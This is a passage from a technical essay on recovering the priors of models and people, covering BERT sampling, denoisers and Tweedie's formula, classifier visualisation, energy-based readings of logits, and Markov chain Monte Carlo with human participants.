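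Finally, the researchers asked 1,016 fluent English speakers to rate how natural 4,040 sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among short sentences, those from the random sampler scored about 10 points below those from Wikipedia, but 15 above those from Metropolis–Hastings, 25 above those from an older type of neural network and 52 above those from a model that predicts each word from the preceding four. The random sampler's longer sentences scored 14 points lower than its short ones, while Wikipedia's scores did not drop with length.

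Some of the low-rated sentences, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters," are grammatical but contradict themselves. Counts of grammatical features, sentence length and BERT's own score together explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Comparing only the statistics of words and grammar would miss much of what sounds strange to people.

BERT's score was a poor guide to naturalness. The highest-scoring sentences were often repetitive, and sentences from Wikipedia tended to score worse than the samples, although people found the Wikipedia sentences more natural. As with the coin problem, this is a good reason to study a prior through representative samples instead of its most probable members.

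The recovered distribution covers only sentences with a given number of tokens, because the chain never changes the length. So it shows which 11-token sentences are likely under BERT, but not how likely a sentence is to have 11 tokens.

Masked diffusion models are newer fill-in-the-blank models that generate text by filling in a fully masked passage. They learn to predict tokens in random orders instead of from left to right (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025). They have a problem similar to BERT's. According to *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025), the model outputs a separate distribution for each blank instead of a joint one. With both words missing in the example, it would give "hot" and "beer" 50% each. Filling both blanks at once would then produce "hot beer" 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the random sampler. Hong, Lee and Ye report in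 *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) that text quality still depends critically on the order in which the blanks are filled, and they train a model to learn the order along with the predictions.

### What a denoiser's correction measures

A denoiser takes a noisy picture and estimates the clean one. To do this well, it must have learned something about what clean pictures look like, and we can recover that information from the corrections it makes.

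Let x be a clean picture and y = x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every pixel. The probability density of a noisy picture adds up all the clean pictures it could have come from:

p(y) = ∫ g(y − x) × p(x) dx

Here g is the density of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of g(y − x) with respect to y is g(y − x) × (x − y)/σ². The gradient of p(y), which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, is therefore

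∇p(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) × g(y − x) × p(x) dx

The next step is to divide both sides by p(y). On the left, ∇p(y)/p(y) is the gradient of log p(y). On the right, Bayes' rule turns g(y − x) × p(x)/p(y) into p(x|y), the probability of each clean picture given the noisy one:

∇ log p(y) = (1/σ²) × (∫ x × p(x|y) dx − y)

The remaining integral is the average clean picture given y. That average is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error, so it is the output x̂(y) of an ideal denoiser trained on squared error. The result is

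(x̂(y) − y)/σ² = ∇ log p(y)

The denoiser's correction, divided by the noise variance, is the gradient of the log probability of noisy pictures. There is no need to guess the loss function or the noise, because the developer chose squared error as the loss and also chose the noise.

We can check this with Observer A, who turned a reading of 20 degrees into an estimate of 10. The correction is −10, and dividing it by the noise variance of 100 gives −0.1. A's prior is centred on 0 and also has a variance of 100, so the readings follow a Gaussian centred on 0 with a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. The slope of its log density at 20 is −20/200, which is also −0.1.

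The check also shows that the identity applies to the distribution of noisy inputs. The slope of A's actual log prior at 20 degrees is −20/100 = −0.2, twice as steep as the slope given by the correction. The two slopes get closer as the noise decreases, and with noise of 1 degree the correction gives −0.198. For pictures, a denoiser's corrections therefore describe nearly clean images at low noise and a blurred version of the prior at high noise.

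The identity dates from the mid-twentieth century and is often called Tweedie's formula. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) notes that diffusion models, which many current image generators use, are based on this link between denoising and probability.

### Drawing pictures from a denoiser

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, used the identity to make a denoiser's expectations visible. They trained a network to clean small patches of photographs without telling it how much noise each patch contained. They then gave it pure noise and repeated one step many times:

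new picture = old picture + h × (x̂ − old picture) + fresh noise

The fraction h sets how much of the correction to apply. The identity implies that each correction moves the picture towards higher probability, and the fresh noise keeps the process from stopping at the first local peak it reaches. As the picture becomes cleaner, the corrections shrink and the denoiser fills in finer details.

Without fresh noise, the process usually took fewer than 40 steps. The results contained sharp contours, shading and sometimes texture, although the network had never been trained to generate images. An identical network trained on handwritten digits produced digits. By holding part of a picture fixed, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli could also use the same denoiser to fill in missing regions or sharpen blurred pictures without further training.

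These pictures show what is probable under the denoiser's prior, but they aren't a fair sample from it. The procedure favors high-probability pictures, and adding more fresh noise led to smoother pictures with higher probability. The results could therefore make the prior look plainer than it is.

### From gradients to probabilities

A gradient shows how probability changes between neighbouring pictures, but it can fail to show which of two very different pictures is more probable. Suppose the clean inputs are numbers in two tight clusters, 90% near −10 and 10% near 10. At low noise, a denoiser moves each reading to the nearest cluster, as it would if the clusters were equally common. Its output reveals the proportions only when the noise is large enough to make the clusters overlap. With a noise standard deviation of 20, inputs from either cluster are equally likely to produce a reading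 of 0, so the best guess for that reading is the overall average, which is −8 for the 90:10 mix and 0 for an equal one.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) built a network that combines this information and outputs the log probability of a picture directly. They trained the network so that its gradient with respect to the picture matches the denoising correction and its output changes correctly with the noise level. At very high noise the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, so its probabilities are known. They use these to fix the scale at every other noise level, so that the probabilities sum to one.

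They trained the network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. To check whether the probabilities depended on the particular photographs used for training, they split the photographs into two groups with no overlap and trained a separate network on each. The two networks gave very different probabilities for the same picture when the training sets were small, but nearly identical ones when each set had 100,000 photographs.

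This agreement shows that the estimates are stable, but two networks with the same architecture could share the same errors. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody knows the true density of photographs. On artificial data with a known density, their method recovered the right values, while training on the denoising gradient at a single noise level failed to. The average probability the network assigned to unseen photographs was also close to that of the best existing models, which is indirect evidence that any shared error is small.

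The most probable photographs in the test set were about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the least probable ones. The most probable showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable were full of dense texture. Changing the brightness barely affected the probability, but raising the contrast lowered it. Textured photographs still appear regularly because there are vastly more possible textured pictures than plain ones, just as there are many more ways to get 60 heads in 100 coin tosses than to get 100.

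*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the approach to tasks such as filling in missing regions, and again finds that plain pictures are more probable than densely textured ones. For photographs, "what the model expects to see" can therefore reasonably mean either the most probable picture, which is nearly blank, or a typical sample, which is not.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) uses a density model of this kind to audit collections of artificial images intended for training. It compares the average and spread of each collection's log probabilities with ImageNet's, and finds that the model assigns low probability to collections resembling noise. These scores describe the density network's prior. A classifier trained on the same photographs could have a different prior because, as Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli note, a network's implicit prior also depends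 on its architecture, training procedure and task.

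## Images synthesised from a classifier's responses

Image classifiers don't output p(x), so researchers have tried using their responses to build pictures that go with a label. Most of these methods recover a template or an extreme example instead of a sample of what the classifier expects. The results sometimes look very much like photographs, but much of that realism often comes from the method rather than the classifier.

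### Averaging noise

Reverse correlation comes from the study of human vision. An experimenter shows an observer thousands of pictures of random noise, often with one of two faint signals added, and sorts the noise by the observer's answer. By chance, some noise patterns resemble one of the signals and tip the answer towards it. Subtracting the averages therefore reveals which pixels matter, and the result is known as a classification image. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the formula as

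c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

The first index is the signal in the picture and the second is the observer's answer. For example, n̄₁₂ is the average noise over trials where the picture contained signal 1 and the observer answered 2.

For a linear observer, c recovers the template. Such an observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers 2 if the total exceeds a threshold. If w is the vector of weights, each noise pattern is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along w can change the answer. In white Gaussian noise the two parts are independent, so the part at right angles averages to zero whatever the answer. All four averages are therefore multiples of w, positive for answer 2 and negative for answer 1, so c is a positive multiple of w.

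Suppose there are two pixels with weights 3 and 4, no signal, a threshold of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise that leads to answer 2 averages (0.48, 0.64), and the rest averages (−0.48, −0.64). Their difference is (0.96, 1.28), which has the same 3:4 ratio as the weights. If the noise in the two pixels were correlated, the difference would not have this ratio.

Raising or lowering the threshold changes the length of c but not its direction. So if the scores of the 90:10 and 50:50 cat-and-dog classifiers were linear in the pixels, both would produce the same classification image. Their different priors would affect only how often each one classified pure noise as "cat".

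Borji and Lin gave a million images of white noise to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and the shapes began to appear after only 10,000 images. The network labelled most of the noise "8", possibly because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits.

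They then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the average it overlapped with most. This was right 25.8% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its averages didn't look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly, so a recognisable picture is not necessarily the one that captures more of the classifier's behaviour. The linear classifier's own weights scored 83.8% when used in the same way. (With ten possible answers, the average noise for one digit also depends on the weights for the other nine, so the proof for two answers doesn't carry over exactly.)

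The method worked much worse on photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the averages did not resemble the objects. For networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Borji and Lin used a million noise images with some of the structure of small photographs. ResNet-152 never assigned 564 of the labels to any noise image, and using its averages to classify real photographs gave the correct label 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The noise images were much smaller than the images the networks had trained on, which may have worsened the results.

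Reverse correlation could still be useful for auditing because it needs only the classifier's answers. In one test, Borji and Lin added a small cross to the corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those pictures as ones. The averages for the resulting network showed a strong response where the cross had been placed.

### The input with the strongest response

Activation maximisation searches for the picture that produces the strongest response. The researcher starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for a label, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats this hundreds of times.

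Even for a perfect classifier, the image that produces the strongest response may be an unlikely one. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by how pointed their ears are. Cats and dogs are equally common, and the pointedness of their ears is normally distributed, with an average of 1 for cats, −1 for dogs, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The log odds of "cat" are then twice the pointedness, so they keep rising without limit, even for ears far more pointed than a typical cat's.

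| Pointedness of the ears | Probability of "cat" | How common among cats, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.0003 |

The search would keep making the ears more pointed, even beyond those of any real cat, because it maximises how well the picture distinguishes cats from dogs. An expected cat, by contrast, is one with a high p(x|c).

With real networks, an unconstrained search usually ends in something that looks like static. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, therefore look for the picture x that minimises

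R(x) + C × loss(x)

For activation maximisation, the loss is the negative of the network's response. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and C sets how much the response counts relative to this penalty. The method also shifts the image by a small random number of pixels at each step, which makes the results crisper.

Bayes' rule explains what R does. Given a concept c,

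log p(x|c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x) + constant

If the response is log p(c|x) and C is 1, then R acts as −log p(x), and the search finds the most probable picture under the combination of the classifier's p(c|x) and a prior chosen by the researcher. In the ear example, using the true mix of cats and dogs as the prior would give a pointedness of 1, the peak for cats, while using a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would give about 0.5 with the same classifier.

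### How much of the picture comes from the added image model

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used their method for feature inversion, which looks for a picture whose activations at some layer match those of a reference photograph. The result shows which pictures produce similar activations at that layer, so it concerns what the layer encodes, as probes do. In the deeper layers of AlexNet, a stronger naturalness penalty had little or no effect on how well the activations matched, but it greatly changed how the pictures looked. Thirteen people compared inversions made with no penalty, a weak one and a strong one, and for the deepest layers they tended to find those made with the strong penalty easiest to understand. Natural and unnatural pictures matched the activations about equally well, so the preference for natural ones came from the penalty.

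Some inversions contained large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks rather than the penalty, because the penalty treats all colours alike.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the simple penalty with a generator, a second network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones, but it was unclear whether the realism came from the classifier or the generator.

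Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered classes had shuffled quarters for one classifier, swapped colour channels for another and blurred pictures for the third. With the same generator, the pictures synthesised for these classes contained cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, which is good evidence that the classifier determines much of the content. However, the realism of the pictures is a poor measure of what a classifier has learned. Picture quality tended to fall as the classifier's architecture became less like the one used to train the generator, even though the other classifiers were more accurate. They also chose the search settings that produced the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly the network responded to it.

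A single synthesised image also shows little of the variety within a class. The synthesised school bus was often off to one side, and only 2% of the school buses in the training set were complete, standard views. When Nguyen and colleagues put such views in a separate class and retrained the classifier, the method produced an entire bus with wheels and windows.

In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018), Palacio, Folz and colleagues started from real photographs instead of noise. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on about 92 million photographs. They then adjusted its reconstruction half so that a fixed classifier would label the reconstructions more accurately. The autoencoder adjusted for AlexNet gave pictures a pink hue, and the one for Inception v3 removed blues and added a yellowish-brown tint.

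Pictures adjusted for one classifier did not always suit another. ResNet-50 correctly classified about 73% of the pictures adjusted for VGG-16, but VGG-16 correctly classified only 7% of those adjusted for ResNet-50. This suggests that the two classifiers use different information in the same photographs. The results don't show that AlexNet expects its inputs to be pink, because the autoencoder can change anything that doesn't hurt the classifier's accuracy. The method estimates a helpful change to a given picture rather than a template or a distribution.

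In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced convincing pictures of volcanoes and winter streets from CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP was not trained to generate images. Fort and Whitaker build each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjust all the layers together to raise the score. They conclude that models like CLIP contain rich generative knowledge.

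Fort and Whitaker's own comparison complicates this conclusion. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns, and adding random shifts, noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models gave only some structure. Including the layers of different resolutions made the pictures look natural. The layers contain nothing about volcanoes, so that knowledge must come from CLIP, but the pictures look natural rather than noisy largely because of the layers. Fort and Whitaker also had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the method from writing the caption into the picture. A picture with the word "volcano" written across it can score very well without looking like a volcano.

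Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) make the same criticism of inversion in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that reconstructing a whole image mixes the effects of all the layers in between with "the inverse's own prior over natural images". They instead use a single layer's output to reconstruct the small patches that layer receives, usually with a linear decoder. They also repeat the measurement with random weights in the layer, to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

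In seven of nine ImageNet classifiers, the decoder recovered nearly 100% of the patches' variance from the first layer but between 10% and 40% from the last, counting only layers that combine neighbouring positions. Trained weights did not consistently preserve more variance than random ones. A similar comparison with random weights would be useful for synthesised pictures, since anything that also appears when the classifier's weights are random cannot be something it learned.

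### Reading a density from the logits

A third approach tries to recover an entire distribution. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f(x)[c] into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(f(x)[c]) / Σ exp(f(x)[k])

where the sum covers every label k. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, propose treating each exponentiated logit as an unnormalised joint probability of the picture and the label:

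p(x, c) = exp(f(x)[c]) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it requires adding up over every possible picture, but it cancels when comparing two pictures. Summing over the labels gives

log p(x) = log Σ exp(f(x)[k]) − log Z

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Its negative is the picture's energy, so pictures with low energy have high probability. Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax, so this interpretation is consistent with all the classifier's outputs.

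Unfortunately, so are infinitely many others. Take any function g(x) that gives one number per picture, and add it to all the logits for that picture. Each exponentiated logit is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), and the new class probabilities are

exp(g(x)) × exp(f(x)[c]) / (exp(g(x)) × Σ exp(f(x)[k])) = p(c|x)

Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. But it raises the log-sum-exp by g(x), so the implied density becomes proportional to exp(g(x)) × p(x). For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first label a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Changing one picture's logits from 2 and 0 to 12 and 10 makes that picture about 22,000 times as probable relative to all the others.

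The function g can be chosen to produce any density q(x). If g(x) is log q(x) minus the log-sum-exp of the original logits, adding g(x) to every logit makes the new log-sum-exp exactly log q(x). Photographs can therefore be common and static rare under the implied density, or the reverse, without any change in the classifier's answers.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this argument to question methods that rely on individual logits. Activation maximisation often maximises a single logit, which in the energy reading means searching for a peak of p(x|c). Adding g(x) to every logit can move that peak anywhere, so two classifiers that give every picture the same class probabilities can have completely different "most cat-like" pictures. Maximising the class probability avoids this ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues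 tried this for similar classes, such as Indian and African elephants, and got distinctive patterns that they could not yet fully interpret.

The log-sum-exp that the energy reading relies on has one particular value in a real network, because the logits do. But that value has no effect on the network's answers, and ordinary training doesn't push it towards the frequency of pictures. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training creates no pressure for shifts in the logits to be systematically related to the image. Even so, changing a picture's brightness did shift the logits of a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. Such regularities may still have nothing to do with probability.

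Srinivas and Fleuret's measurements give a more direct reason to doubt that a classifier's logits measure what it expects to see. They added random noise to pictures and compared the implied densities before and after, which doesn't require Z. An ordinary ResNet-18 gave the noisy versions *higher* density than the originals, which would mean it expects noisy pictures more than clean ones.

### Training the density in

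Grathwohl and colleagues fix the ambiguity by training the network's log-sum-exp as well as its label predictions. This raises the density of real pictures and lowers the density of pictures sampled from the model. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network was 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify, and it could also generate recognisable pictures.

The density only partly distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. When one of each was picked at random, the CIFAR-10 picture had the higher density about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Grathwohl and colleagues also point out that a picture can have high density and still almost never occur as a sample, like the run of 100 heads.

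Training p(x) also changes the classifier. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of such a network with the same architecture and data, ranging from one that learned only p(c|x) to one that learned only p(x). They compared the versions with people on six kinds of task, including judging how glossy a surface is and naming objects whose shape and texture conflict. An intermediate version always matched people most closely. So density training affects which features the network uses, and a researcher who adds it to a classifier learns the new network's prior, not the original's.

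### Generative inference from recognition networks

In recent work, Toosi and Miller argue that networks trained only for recognition do learn something about the distribution of their inputs. In *Generative Inference*, they take the feedback signals that normally adjust a network's weights during training and, with the weights fixed, use them to adjust its activations towards a goal, such as greater confidence in its answer. This produces patterns from noise and can fill in contours that people also see in incomplete figures. Their *Illusions as Features* applies the idea to Rubin's vase, which people can see as a vase or as two faces. A network trained on faces produced face-like patterns, and one trained on ImageNet produced vase-like ones.

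*Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception* offers a theoretical explanation: under certain assumptions, the gradients of the classification error point in directions that are informative about the data distribution p(x). One advantage of these gradients over those of single logits is that they don't change when the same function g(x) is added to every logit. This invariance also means they can't identify p(x) by themselves, so their link to it depends on the assumptions.

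Robustness might provide part of that link. Toosi and Miller's claim in *Illusions as Features* concerns robust networks. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training a network to resist adversarial changes has effects similar to training its implied density. They found that penalising large gradients during training made synthesised pictures less noisy. An independent classifier recognised 80% of these pictures and 59% of those from the ordinary network, although none looked realistic.

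The result with Rubin's vase shows that training affects what the method produces, but it doesn't show that the patterns reflect how common faces and vases were in the training images. A network whose labels are all people's identities has no label for a vase, so raising its confidence will favour faces. A more informative experiment would train two networks on the same labels and kinds of picture in different proportions, and test whether the patterns follow those proportions.

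## How a chain of choices can sample from a prior

Pictures synthesised from a classifier's responses mostly show templates or extreme cases. Psychologists had a similar problem with people, who cannot write down a probability for every possible giraffe or friendly face, but they found a way to get representative samples. A person answers many simple questions, each answer determines the next question, and the answers form a Markov chain. If the person answers according to certain rules, the chain's stationary distribution is the one the researcher wants to know. Later studies put an AI model in the person's place, so they depend on the same rules.

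### Choosing between two stimuli

Statisticians call this way of drawing samples Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. In a common version, a computer proposes a random change to the current state, and an acceptance rule determines whether the chain moves there or stays. Sanborn and Griffiths had people make this decision instead. Each person saw the current stimulus and the proposed one, unlabelled and in random positions, and picked the one that belonged to a given category. The chosen stimulus became the current one for the next trial.

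This works if people's choices follow the Barker rule, an acceptance rule from 1965. It accepts a proposed state x* with probability

π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x))

where x is the current state and π is the distribution to sample from. To see that π is then stationary, take a chain that is at each state x with probability π(x). If q is the probability of proposing x* from x, the share of steps that go from x to x* is

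π(x) × q × π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x))

Swapping x and x* doesn't change this expression if the computer is as likely to propose x* from x as x from x*. The chain therefore moves from x* to x as often as from x to x*, a condition called detailed balance. Each state gains as much probability as it loses at each step, so the distribution stays at π.

For example, a person might expect a lemon to be yellow with probability 0.6, orange with 0.3 and green with 0.1. When the chain is at yellow and the computer proposes orange, the person accepts with probability 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. The table leaves out q, which is the same for every pair.

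| Pair | Flow from the first to the second | Flow back |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and orange | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 |
| Yellow and green | 0.6 × 1/7 = 0.086 | 0.1 × 6/7 = 0.086 |
| Orange and green | 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 | 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075 |

If the chain were instead at yellow 80% of the time and at orange 10%, the flow from yellow to orange would be four times the flow back, which would push the chain towards the right proportions.

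It isn't obvious that people choose this way. Sanborn and Griffiths start from a person who knows that one of the two stimuli comes from category c and the other from some background distribution g(x). By Bayes' rule, if neither stimulus is favoured in advance, the odds that x₁ is the member of the category are

p(x₁|c) × g(x₂) / (p(x₂|c) × g(x₁))

If g is flat, or nearly the same for two similar stimuli, it cancels, and the odds are p(x₁|c) to p(x₂|c). A person who then chooses each stimulus with the probability that it is the right one follows the Barker rule, so the chain samples from p(x|c).

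Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching. It's a slightly strange strategy, because it would be right only 56% of the time, while always picking yellow over orange would be right 67% of the time. But people often do it, and the same formula has long fit human choices between two options.

### Fish, animals and fruit

To test the method on a known distribution, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people that fish from the ocean could be any height, while the heights of fish from a fish farm followed a bell curve. Each of four groups learned a different bell curve. People then chose which of two fish came from the farm. The average heights in the chains came close to the averages people had trained on. The chains' standard deviations were larger for groups trained on wider curves, but they tended to be larger than the true standard deviations.

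Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, give a fuller account of this work and add an experiment with a wider bell curve, whose standard deviation was 3.9 millimetres instead of 3.1 or 1.3. The chains recovered the wider curve correctly, whether people picked the fish that came from the farm, the better example of a farm fish, or the fish more likely to have come from the farm. Sanborn and colleagues therefore suspect that perceptual noise affected the results for the narrower curves, since the same amount of noise affects a narrow distribution more than a wide one.

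They then tested categories that people already knew. Eight people made 999 choices for each of the four stick-figure animals, which had nine adjustable features. They discarded the first 250 states of each chain, about half the length of an average chain, as burn-in. The average giraffe, horse, cat and dog from these chains tended to look like the right animal. Cats had the longest tails and the shortest heads, and the cat and dog samples overlapped far more with each other than with the giraffes.

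Unlike classification images, which reveal the boundary between two categories, samples from p(x|c) show where a category's members are concentrated.

A final experiment, on apples, oranges and grapes, shows that such chains can easily mislead. One person's samples fell into several separate clusters, which could mean either that the person's idea of an apple had several peaks or that the chains had not yet settled. In simulations, three unsettled chains could produce just as many clusters from a category with a single peak. An acceptance rate of 20 to 40% is often considered good, but people in the experiment accepted only 2.5 to 15% of the proposals, probably because the proposed changes were too large.

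*Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to large databases of real images and texts, so it no longer requires stimuli with adjustable features.

### One slider at a time

A choice between two stimuli provides at most one bit of information, so these chains are slow. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) replaced the choice with a slider. The slider controls one feature of the stimulus, such as the hue of a colour, and the person moves it to where the stimulus best fits the concept. The next trial starts from the resulting stimulus and varies a different feature.

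This is a human version of Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that redraws one coordinate at a time from its distribution given all the others. A stimulus drawn from the target distribution still follows that distribution after each step, because the probability of the unchanged coordinates multiplied by the probability of the new value given them is the joint probability.

The method avoids the problem with single slices through a distribution because it doesn't keep the other features fixed. In the friendly-face example, where smiles and eyes had a correlation of 0.8, a chain that starts with the eyes at 1.5 moves on average to a smile of 1.2, then to eyes of 0.96, and so on towards the overall average of 0. Halving the influence of the starting face takes about three adjustments. With a correlation of 0.99 it would take 69, so strongly related features can make this method slow too.

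Harrison and colleagues also explain people's randomness differently. They assume that a person gives every slider position a score, that each score contains some random noise, and that the person picks the position with the highest total. If the noise is independent for each position and follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with one longer tail, then the probability of choosing position i is

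exp(γ × uᵢ) / Σ exp(γ × uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the score without noise, the sum covers all positions, and γ is larger when there is less noise. If the score is the log of p(x|c), the chain's stationary distribution is proportional to p(x|c) raised to the power γ. With only two positions and γ = 1, the formula becomes the Barker rule. People no longer have to match probabilities on purpose, because noisy maximising has the same effect. The score can also be something other than a probability, such as how pleasant a chord sounds.

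The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for a slider, because neighbouring positions look almost the same and probably share most of their noise. People may also skip some positions. Harrison and colleagues discuss both problems but expect the second to have little effect, since people tend to concentrate on the promising part of the slider.

#### Colours, voices, chords and faces

The comparison between the two methods used eight words with familiar colours, including "lemon", "lavender" and "chocolate". Each word had five chains of 30 steps per method, and each step in a chain came from a different person. A separate group of 322 people then rated how well the resulting colours fitted the words. The slider chains reached good colours faster and got higher ratings than the choice chains. Both results held after adjusting for the longer time that slider trials take. Varying the wording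 of the question or the size of the proposed changes did not bring the choice chains up to the same level. With small changes, they often failed to reach the right part of the colour space, and with large ones they reached it but did not converge on a precise colour.

Ratings are highest for the best examples of a colour, though, so a sampler that returned the same perfect yellow every time would score very well. Harrison and colleagues therefore also had people rate 4,000 random colours, to measure independently how well every hue fits each word. The choice chains had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as red for "grass" and blue for "lemon", probably because they had not settled. They had only 30 choices for three dimensions, while the fish chains had 80 trials for one. The experiment is good evidence that sliders are faster, but it doesn't show that choice chains would still give the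 wrong distribution if they ran for longer.

In a third version of the experiment, ten people set each slider and the chain continued from their average. This raised the ratings further and almost eliminated the poor samples, but it took 312 participants instead of 53. For the same total participant time, single answers did better at first, but averages did better later.

Averaging also changes what the chain samples. The average of ten answers varies less than one answer does, so it acts like an increase in γ. If the distribution is a bell curve, averaging ten independent answers is the same as raising the distribution to the tenth power, which makes its standard deviation about a third as large. The chain then mostly shows the best example of the concept and says little about the range of acceptable ones. With two separate peaks, the average can even land between them, at a value that nobody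 chose. (For hue, where 0 and 360 degrees are both red, the researchers used a circular average. The ordinary average of 350 and 10 would be 180, which is cyan.)

Other experiments extended the slider method to speech and music. In one, 110 people adjusted seven features of a recorded sentence, such as its speed and pitch, to make it sound angry, happy or sad. Sad speech came out slow, with a narrow range of pitch. In another, people tuned three-note chords to sound pleasant. The sliders could stop anywhere between the notes of a piano, but the chords in the chains still clustered around the standard intervals of Western music.

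To produce faces that fit six adjectives, including "trustworthy" and "intelligent", 293 Americans moved ten sliders that controlled StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs. Each step averaged five people's answers. After one pass through the ten sliders, new raters already agreed that the faces fitted the adjectives.

A chain that passes from person to person reflects the group as a whole and may not match any individual in it. Harrison and colleagues ran the speech experiment with chains within one person and chains across people and got similar results, but this may not hold where people disagree more.

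The same idea works without sliders. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) showed people a grid of 16 red or white tiles with one tile covered, and asked for the colour that would make the pattern follow a very simple rule. Another person then saw the completed grid with a different tile covered. Yamakoshi and colleagues used the same procedure on BERT, with words instead of tiles. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as people's prior expectations about such grids. Because the question mentions a simple rule, the result is closer to p(x|c), with "follows a simple rule" as the concept.

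Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network to predict covered tiles in the people's grids. It was over 99% accurate, and they used it to run another chain. The network's grids had about as many red tiles as the people's grids, but when people had to uncover the red tiles in a hidden grid, they did significantly better on grids from the human chain. A judge can match nearly all of another judge's individual answers and still produce a noticeably different distribution, because a chain repeats small differences many times.

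### Guesses that become the next person's evidence

Iterated learning recovers a prior over hypotheses, p(h), instead of a distribution over stimuli. It began as a model of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner sees some data, guesses the hypothesis behind them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) prove in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that if the learners share a prior and each samples a guess from the posterior, the stationary distribution of the chain of guesses is that prior.

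The proof takes three steps. Start with a hypothesis h drawn from the prior. The data that it produces then have the overall probability

Σ p(d|h) × p(h) = p(d)

where the sum covers every hypothesis. The next learner sees d and guesses h′ with probability p(h′|d), which by Bayes' rule is p(d|h′) × p(h′) / p(d). Adding up over all possible data gives the probability of the new guess:

Σ p(d) × p(d|h′) × p(h′) / p(d) = p(h′) × Σ p(d|h′) = p(h′)

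The factor p(d) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible data given h′ sum to one. So if one guess follows the prior, the next one does too.

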